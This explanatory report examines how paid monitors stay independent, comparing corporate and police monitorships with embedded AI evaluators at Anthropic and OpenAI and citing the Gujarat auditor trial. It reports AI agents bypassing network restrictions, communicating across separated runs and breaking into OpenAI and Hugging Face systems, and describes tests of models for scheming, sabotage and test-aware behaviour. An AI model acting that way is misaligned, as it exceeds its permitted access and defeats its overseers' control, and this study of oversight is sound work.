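# Keeping third-party monitors of AI developers independent when the monitored firm pays them

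## What is a monitor, and why does it matter who pays?

A monitor is an outside person or organisation that checks whether a company or public body meets its obligations. A monitorship is the whole arrangement, including the monitor's appointment, mandate, payment and reports, and how it ends. In the United States, prosecutors have required monitors at companies that broke the law, and judges have appointed them to oversee police departments that violated residents' rights. The monitored body almost always pays the monitor.

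AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to admit outside examiners. In November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access to some of its systems, staff and documents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations that will take part. No court or prosecutor ordered these assessments, but the evaluators still depend on the company they examine, a problem that company and police monitors have faced for decades.

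Root (2014), in *The Monitor-“Client” Relationship*, describes the traditional monitor as an agent who makes sure, on behalf of one party, that another complies. So there are three parties: the monitored body, the monitor, and the backing authority, meaning the prosecutor, court, regulator or board that receives the findings and can act on them. Monitors have also been called "independent consultants", "trustees" and "administrators". The Justice Department's *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021) defines a monitor by whether the job is to check compliance, whatever the title.

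Monitors are in an awkward position because they work for the backing authority but are paid by the body they monitor. Governments accept this because it moves the cost of enforcement from the public to the wrongdoer, and because they often lack the staff to do the work themselves. After the US housing crash, five large banks agreed to follow more than 300 standards for handling mortgages. The banks paid for all the checking, which took what the National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the states' chief legal officers, calls "a small army of professionals".

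### Company monitors

A company monitorship usually begins with a settlement agreement, in which a company avoids or ends a prosecution by accepting conditions. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the government files charges but doesn't pursue them as long as the company meets the conditions, while under a non-prosecution agreement it files no charges. Both kinds of agreement can require a monitor, as can a guilty plea.

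The Association of Attorneys General traces the first recognised monitorship in a federal criminal case to 1995, when a court sentenced the utility Consolidated Edison for hiding facts about a steam-pipe explosion. Ford and Hess, in *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, counted at least 44 monitorships that the Justice Department had imposed through settlements, almost all of them from 2003 or later. They also interviewed monitors, regulators and compliance consultants, and found that monitorships varied widely but shared a basic structure. The company hires and pays a monitor, who usually spends 18 to 36 months reviewing the company's reforms and reporting to the government on its progress.

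Most of a monitor's work is meant to prevent future wrongdoing. According to Root, the monitor studies the wrongdoing that investigators have already found, works out why the company's controls failed to stop it, and recommends changes.

*Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) sets out how federal prosecutors in the Justice Department's Criminal Division choose a monitor. The company proposes three to five candidates and says which one it prefers. Prosecutors interview them and can ask for other names. They recommend one candidate to a standing committee of officials, and the office of the Deputy Attorney General then gives final approval. The company must promise not to employ the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends. The settlement caps the monitor's hourly rates, and the division approves a cost estimate before each phase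 of the work.

Judges have little to do with any of this. The monitor's reports go to the government and the company, and settlement agreements frequently keep them confidential, according to Winston Taylor's *Building Trust From Day One* (2026), a law firm's guide to the subject. (The mortgage monitor, who filed regular public reports with a court, was an exception.)

Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise* reports that two monitors cost the commodities group Glencore $142 million over 2023 and 2024. Few companies now face such costs. By Winston Taylor's count, the Justice Department's Fraud Section imposed five monitorships in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025.

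### Police monitors

A police monitorship is based on a consent decree, which is a court order, agreed to by the parties, that requires a public body to reform under supervision. The Justice Department first investigates whether a police department has a "pattern or practice" of unlawful conduct, such as excessive force or discriminatory stops. If it finds one, it usually negotiates a detailed list of reforms with the city, and a federal judge turns the list into an order. A city that breaks the order risks contempt of court. The Justice Department's *Civil Settlement Agreements and Consent Decrees Involving State and Local Governmental Entities* (2023) contrasts consent decrees with out-of-court agreements, which federal lawyers can enforce only by suing for breach of contract.

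*Monitoring Law Enforcement Consent Decrees*, a guide by Barge, Friedman and McGough for people new to the work, describes the usual way to appoint a monitor. The city and the Justice Department advertise for a monitoring team and interview the applicants. They then either agree on a recommendation or give the judge a shortlist, often of three. The judge appoints the monitor, who from then on works only for the judge.

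The city usually pays the monitor through the federal court, where it keeps money in an account. Each month the monitor submits an invoice, which the city and the Justice Department review before it goes to the judge. If the judge finds it reasonable, the court pays the monitor from the account. In a few places the city pays the monitor directly, and the judge steps in only when there is a dispute.

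Police monitors usually report publicly because the residents whom the decree protects have no other way to follow its progress. The Justice Department's 2021 review asked for even more openness, including publication of monitors' methods and bills.

### Auditors, inspectors and consultants

Several other professions check on organisations, and they are easiest to tell apart by who appoints them, who pays them, who receives their findings and who can dismiss them.

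For a consultant, the client is the answer to all four questions. For a government inspector it is the state, and the inspected business has no say. A company's board or shareholders choose its financial auditor, the company pays, investors read the opinion, and the company can hire a different firm the next year. With a company monitor, the company pays, but the government approves the appointment and receives the findings. The company cannot simply dismiss the monitor, because the settlement agreement sets out how the monitor can be replaced and the government must approve the new candidate. A police monitor serves at the discretion of the judge.

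Root also distinguishes monitors from auditors by when they act. Auditors are gatekeepers who use their own reputation to assure investors that a company's accounts can be trusted, and they can refuse to do so before any harm occurs. A monitor arrives after the failure, and Root argues that it therefore need not fear being fired for reporting a violation. That holds when a government backs the appointment, but it would not hold for an examiner the company invited on its own initiative.

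In practice the categories overlap. The Justice Department's list of monitors included one at Aurora Foods, but Ford and Hess point out that the agreement described that monitor as an "outside consultant" who would advise on a compliance programme. An evaluator inside an AI developer is also hard to classify. The developer invites the evaluator, as a client would invite a consultant, but the evaluator expects to publish, which consultants rarely do.

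### Five points of influence

A monitored body can influence its monitor at five points: selection, money, scope, publication and ending.

A company can influence the choice of its monitor without corruption. Ford and Hess found that candidates often make a presentation to the company, which lets managers judge their personality as well as their skill. A company that draws up the list of candidates can also leave off anyone it fears, and the government can veto only the names on the list.

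Whoever pays a monitor can influence it through the size of the fee and by questioning invoices or delaying payment. In police cases, the city's taxpayers fund the monitor whether or not the money passes through a court account, but the account stops city officials from withholding payment after a bad report.

Scope is what the monitor is entitled to examine, by which methods and for which period. Ford and Hess sort company monitors into four types, from narrow to broad. An Advisor only advises on the compliance programme. An Auditor verifies that the company is doing what it says, and an Associate does the same while working as a partner to management. An Autocrat can order changes. An honest monitor can still miss a problem that falls outside the agreed scope. Root quotes the French oil company Total's 2013 settlement, which had the monitor rely as far as possible on information Total supplied.

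Publication covers who reads the findings, who sees the drafts and who may cut them. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, so readers could at least take it into account.

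If the monitored body can end a monitor's work early, the monitor is under an implicit threat. In company cases, the government decides when a monitorship ends, and it ended both Glencore monitorships early in 2025. In police cases, the judge decides, and normally waits until the department has complied for a sustained period. Some police monitorships have run for well over a decade.

Evaluators now starting work inside AI developers negotiate their terms with those developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, limited to the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,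 credits OpenAI for doing this voluntarily, but this also means that no one outside the company can force it to continue.

| | Company monitor | Police monitor | Evaluator inside an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | Company proposes, government approves | City and Justice Department screen, judge appoints | Developer invites |
| **Money** | Company pays; government caps rates and approves estimates | City pays, usually through the court; judge approves invoices | Developer supplies access; the two sides settle any fee between them |
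| **Scope** | Settlement agreement and work plan | Consent decree and monitoring plan | Agreement with the developer |
| **Publication** | Reports to government and company, often confidential | Usually public | Public reports on agreed terms, sometimes subject to the developer's approval |
| **Ending** | Fixed term, which the government can shorten or extend | Judge decides, after sustained compliance | Fixed pilot; renewal needs the developer's consent |

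### Independence in fact and in appearance

A monitor is independent in fact if the monitored body's wishes do not influence the findings, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider has no reason to suspect that they do. A monitor can have one kind of independence without the other. When prosecutors began investigating the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, it hired Frederick Lacey, a former federal judge, as an adviser, and he later became its monitor under the settlement. That history makes him appear less independent. But Ford and Hess recount that Lacey went on to recommend that the company dismiss the chief executive who had hired him.

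A monitor can declare no conflicts of interest and still drift towards serving the body it watches, whether through money, access, familiarity or hope of future work. This drift is called capture, and it is harder to spot than a conflict of interest. Some of it has nothing to do with fees. Barge and colleagues warn that a police monitor who drafts a department's policies and designs its training may become too involved to judge the results objectively.

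Since nobody can inspect a monitor's motives, the rules mostly address what outsiders can see. Galeotti requires candidates to be free of conflicts of interest and of the appearance of them, and to certify that they have not worked for the company in the previous two years. But the regulators and monitors whom Ford and Hess interviewed said that capture was ultimately prevented by a monitor's professional reputation and integrity. They may be right, but monitors have an obvious reason to think so. Reputation can also only deter a monitor from writing a bad report if somebody would find out about it, and very few people can when reports stay confidential.

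### Two opposite incentives

Payment by the monitored body creates two opposite dangers. A monitor may be lenient in the hope that the same client, or another like it, will hire the monitor again. Or a monitor may keep finding fault because each extra month of non-compliance brings another month of fees. Which danger is greater depends on who controls the next payment. Examiners have a financial reason to be lenient if managers choose them and can choose someone else next time, whereas a monitor has a financial reason to be severe if a judge keeps it in place until the department complies.

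The complaint that monitors bill endlessly comes up mainly in police cases. Barge and colleagues attribute some of it to confusion about whom the monitor works for. Barge is a former police monitor, so this is partly a defence of his own trade. The Justice Department took the complaint seriously enough in 2021 to recommend annual caps on fees and experiments with flat rates. Neither quite solves the problem, because a monitor paid a flat monthly fee still has a reason to prolong the job, and an annual cap doesn't limit the number of years.

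Term limits do address how long a monitor serves. The same review proposed that monitors serve two or three years and then seek reappointment, with the judge first asking the parties and the public how well the monitor had done. But the city is one of those parties, so a monitor who wants a second term has a reason to keep it content. Term limits therefore bring back a little of the danger that the monitor will go easy on the city, though this should be limited because the judge still decides.

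The main defence against leniency by company monitors is the ban on working for the monitored company afterwards. But monitors can still hope for work from other companies, which may prefer someone with a reputation for being reasonable. Ford and Hess found that many monitors served only once, which weakens the motive to be lenient, but that some lawyers made a substantial part of their living from monitorships and internal investigations. One regulator told them that the agency had stopped requiring the ban in every case because it burdened both sides. Researchers have since run experiments on auditors in other industries to test how much more lenient they are when the client pays them.

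For an evaluator working inside an AI developer, being invited back may matter more than any fee, because it can't evaluate anything without access to the models and staff. Even an evaluator that takes no payment could have a good deal to lose from a report the developer dislikes.

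## Who is examining AI developers from outside, and who invited them?

Anyone can test an AI model once it is on sale. An outsider needs the company's permission to see a model earlier, or to see how the company uses it and guards against its faults. AI developers first gave that permission for tests of unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few evaluators into their offices.

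### Tests before release

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The outside teams use their own methods and report on a particular ability. For GPT-5, they examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive the people overseeing it, help plan laboratory experiments or attack computer systems.

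In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says that the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs tested its o3 model. They received checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) as well as the final candidates for launch. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol for sabotage, strategic deception and scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developer doesn't want).

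Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have never promised much outside evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes their safety policies, which say that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use outside evaluations "as appropriate" and that OpenAI uses them "when available and feasible". Each company therefore decides whether to have an outside evaluation at all.

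Most testers also worked remotely, sending requests to a model and studying its answers. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), gives three reasons this isn't enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a model with bad goals could do harm in that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the controls around the model, including whether the company's monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to an alarm. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

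METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* partly addressed these objections by assessing whole companies instead of individual releases. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. The companies also supplied unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI, but METR still relied largely on what they chose to tell it about their internal activities. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what METR could disclose in the public version. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of product launches.

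### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The employee found weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Charnock and colleagues call this exercise the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems.

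The second embedded assessment followed a security incident at OpenAI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises an account of the incident by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The incident supports Apollo's argument, because a test of a finished model just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

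METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents had behaved. Their staff worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. They needed to question the model involved and look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, but could do neither. There was so much material that they had to give a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

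Charnock and colleagues point out that both exercises were narrow by design, since one was a trial and the other an inquiry into a single incident. Still, the exercises showed that a developer could host outsiders without stopping its work.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that AI developers should improve their most capable models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, whatever its rivals did. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

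According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such access lets evaluators judge how the company operates and whether it keeps its safety commitments. They can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and talk directly to staff.

Leaders of other companies offered encouragement. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote Elon Musk of xAI, who wrote "Dario is right", and report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details still needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. On 14 September, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct that forbids its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning from human auditors. But the code sets rules only for models and doesn't give any auditor access to the company. Google DeepMind, Microsoft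 and xAI do not appear to have admitted embedded evaluators by early December 2026.

### Who is inside Anthropic

On 18 September, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assess whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend, known as alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build the capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial stake in the technology it will assess.

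The arrangement closest to Amodei's pledge is with METR. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto them.

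Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station resident examiners at the largest banks. The working conditions may be similar, but bank examiners have a legal right to be there, while METR's team is there at Anthropic's invitation.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and has begun talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Over the previous year, METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In early November, METR published a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the concern that report caused among researchers, some of whom called for new regulation. So an invited evaluator can at least publish findings that bring unwelcome attention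 to the company that invited it.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI took longer to choose its evaluators. On 22 September it first published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A week later, Apollo Research responded with its own list, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and warned that the exercise might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight.

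Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with outsiders. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni, who also took part in that investigation, was a founding member of Apollo. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three denied that they were the source of a leak to the press and wrote that their abrupt dismissal had left colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what they could share with outside experts. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, the fear described in the letter would be a problem for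 embedded evaluators, who learn a good deal from talking with staff.

On 16 November OpenAI announced its pilot with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first assessments cover the alignment of models and the safeguards around them during training and internal use.

Apollo has the broadest question, which is whether a model could covertly work against its developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

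- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo plans two public reports, one on the incentives in training and another on the remaining claims.

METR plans two assessments of OpenAI. The first will look for misbehaviour, including any that OpenAI's own tests missed, in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. The second will examine OpenAI's monitoring systems, but in November the two sides had only a preliminary agreement on it.

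Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests in a pilot, for which it is taking no payment. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept for internal use. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right, because an expert who reports mainly to the company that invited it is closer to a consultant than to a monitor. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and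 that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests independence of mind, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to act as an independent assessor of a company that might have owned it.

| Date (2026) | Evaluator and host | Subject | People and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | METR at Anthropic | Systems that watch Anthropic's AI agents | One person, three weeks |
| July–August | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident | Six days on site |
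| September | Accenture at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Investment planned over five years |
| October | METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, following a pledge of permanent access |
| November | Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people, four months |
| November | METR at OpenAI | One large training run, then monitoring systems | Two assessments planned |
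| November | Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | A team of interpretability researchers |
| December | Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |

### What OpenAI promised and what it signed

Altman promised employee-like access, but two of the four assessors say they did not get it. Transluce said in its announcement that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo said the terms of the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

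OpenAI responds that this is a beginning. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in checking safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it also said that standards were lacking.

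Critics have compared OpenAI's pilot with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and accepts that the pilot may well satisfy the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But OpenAI cited the Accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign of retreat. He still hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

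The critics are right on the plain meaning of the words. It is harder to know whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or only started small. The follow-up that Transluce expects in early 2027 should provide some evidence either way.

Within three weeks of the announcement, OpenAI and Apollo were also disputing whether OpenAI was honouring the pilot's narrower terms. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, who said OpenAI now took the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended. He also accused Apollo of trying to influence a decision while talks were under way.

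Both men could be right if OpenAI meant to start with part of one model's training and widen access later. But its announcement had offered Apollo a selection of released and unreleased models for the first stage alone, which would be much more. Nightingale concluded that the access was too limited to test the four claims. Talks were continuing in early December.

### The GovAI proposal

The fullest proposal for how embedded assessments should work is the paper by Charnock and colleagues, most of whom are at GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI. They argue that working on site has five benefits:

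- Evaluators can see sensitive systems under physical security, without the developer sending anything outside.
- They can examine risks that depend on how the company uses AI internally.
- They can follow up unexpected findings, because they have the context and can ask the people involved.
- They can find weaknesses before these lead to an incident.
- After an incident they can start work quickly, since they already know the systems and have agreed the terms of access.

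Charnock and colleagues consider three drawbacks of outside evaluation: the risk to trade secrets, the time it takes both sides, and developers' fear that evaluators will uncover something improper. They think that vetting evaluators, supervising them and making them wait before joining a competitor can protect secrets, and that standard contracts can save time. The fear of exposure is harder to address because uncovering improper conduct is part of an outside evaluator's job. They propose managing it with clear rules on publication and redaction, which might reassure a developer that its secrets are safe without easing its fear that evaluators will expose its mistakes.

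Most of the paper covers seven design questions. For each, it gives a range of options and recommends a minimum.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work |
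| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after events or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of them in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
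| Who hears about serious concerns? | No one in particular, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body |

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have a permanent presence at AI developers because the developers change their models and systems so quickly. An evaluator who leaves after a month cannot tell whether a safeguard still works, or whether the developer fixed the problems in the report. Where a permanent presence isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues accept regular visits as a stopgap. They also want the developer to give a reason whenever it refuses a request for information, and to publish its plans for acting on the evaluators' recommendations.

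METR's role at Anthropic comes closest by this measure, and OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months are stopgaps. None of OpenAI's four assessors appears to focus mainly on agents' security controls and permissions, even though the Hugging Face incident began when agents got around network restrictions.

The paper lists evaluators' independence among the terms to agree in advance, but none of its seven questions is specifically about who chooses or pays the evaluators. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have each chosen their evaluators.

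## Does a monitor report differently when the monitored firm pays?

A monitor who finds something embarrassing can report it and risk losing future work, or leave it out and risk getting caught. A simple model compares these risks. A monitor who cares only about money gains by reporting the finding only if

qS > dV

Here q is the chance that someone later discovers the concealment, and S is what the monitor would then lose, such as its licence, its other clients or its good name. The added chance of losing future work because of the report is d, and V is the value of that work. The monitor's expected loss is therefore qS if it conceals the finding and dV if it reports it.

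Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor hopes for future work worth $6 million, and an unfavorable report would raise the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. Reporting then costs the monitor $3 million on average. If concealment has a 5% chance of being discovered and discovery would cost $20 million, concealment costs $1 million on average, so the monitor does better by keeping quiet. A high enough chance of discovery would reverse the result, as would making the future work almost independent of the report.

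| | q | S | qS | d | V | dV | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.05 | $20m | $1m | 0.5 | $6m | $3m | Conceal |
| Discovery more likely | 0.2 | $20m | $4m | 0.5 | $6m | $3m | Report |
| Future work nearly safe | 0.05 | $20m | $1m | 0.05 | $6m | $0.3m | Report |

If only one figure changes, the monitor switches to reporting once q rises above 0.15 or d falls below about 0.17. Raising the penalty, S, above $60 million could also make it report, but a small organisation may not have that much to lose.

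The fee for the current job doesn't appear in the formula because the monitor earns it whatever it reports. The company's money influences the monitor mainly when the company can also withhold payment or decide who gets the next job. The company that pays the monitor usually also chooses it, so the effect of payment alone is hard to measure.

The model is crude. Many monitors would report a serious problem even at a loss. Leniency also usually comes from smaller choices, such as softening the wording or not looking very hard, rather than a single decision to hide something. And the model leaves out the incentive to prolong the work. Still, it makes the testable predictions that monitors will be more lenient when the monitored firm controls their future work and less lenient when someone may check their findings.

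### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose the auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking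 all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
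- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the old system. For particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while the re-checks found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

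The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it audited a plant in the new system. More honest firms joining the new system therefore can't explain the result. In Gujarat, a firm's honesty depended a good deal on the terms under which it worked. This counts against the view of the monitors and regulators who told Ford and Hess that professional integrity is what ultimately prevents capture.

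The result is also evidence against a more pessimistic theory. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If that fully explained auditors' bias, new incentives would have made little difference.

#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Plants in the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28% in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The exact size is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the old system strongly affected the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated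 reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator took severe action mostly against extreme violations. It warned of closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over. Accurate reports therefore put much more pressure on the dirtiest plants than on those slightly over the limit.

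#### Why the trial cannot isolate payment

Every plant in the new system received all the changes at once because the sample was too small to test each change separately. So we can't tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from plants no longer paying their monitors directly.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still take a bribe. Re-checks alone would have been weak if plants could choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors business. Random assignment would not have helped much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

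There are some clues about the separate parts, though they don't come from random assignment. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system had been falling, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy began to affect their pay at the start of the second year. Under the old system, auditors were more accurate soon after someone re-checked their work, apparently because they realised it could happen again.

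In the model's terms, random assignment brought d close to zero and re-checks raised q. The higher fee fixed a separate problem, which is that even an independent auditor will produce a bad report if they can't afford to take measurements.

Gujarat later kept only some of the trial's design. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, the regulator approved a permanent reform in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015. J-PAL explains that software now assigns the auditors at random, while the plants pay a fixed cost. This seems a sensible way to let plants pay for audits without choosing their auditors, although the trial did not test random assignment with the plants paying.

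Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. The trial also lasted only two years, and the people doing the re-checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Bond ratings after the borrower began to pay

A change in who paid for bond ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Rating agencies grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

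*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. This increase was worth roughly 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year to the issuer in 1974 (over $222,000 in 2010 money).

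Moody's ratings serve as a benchmark because they should also have risen if bonds had simply become safer in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The model predicts this pattern, since larger fees mean a larger V.

The study has an obvious weakness compared with the Gujarat trial, because nobody re-checked the bonds. The comparison shows that S&P became more generous, but not which ratings were right. S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying.

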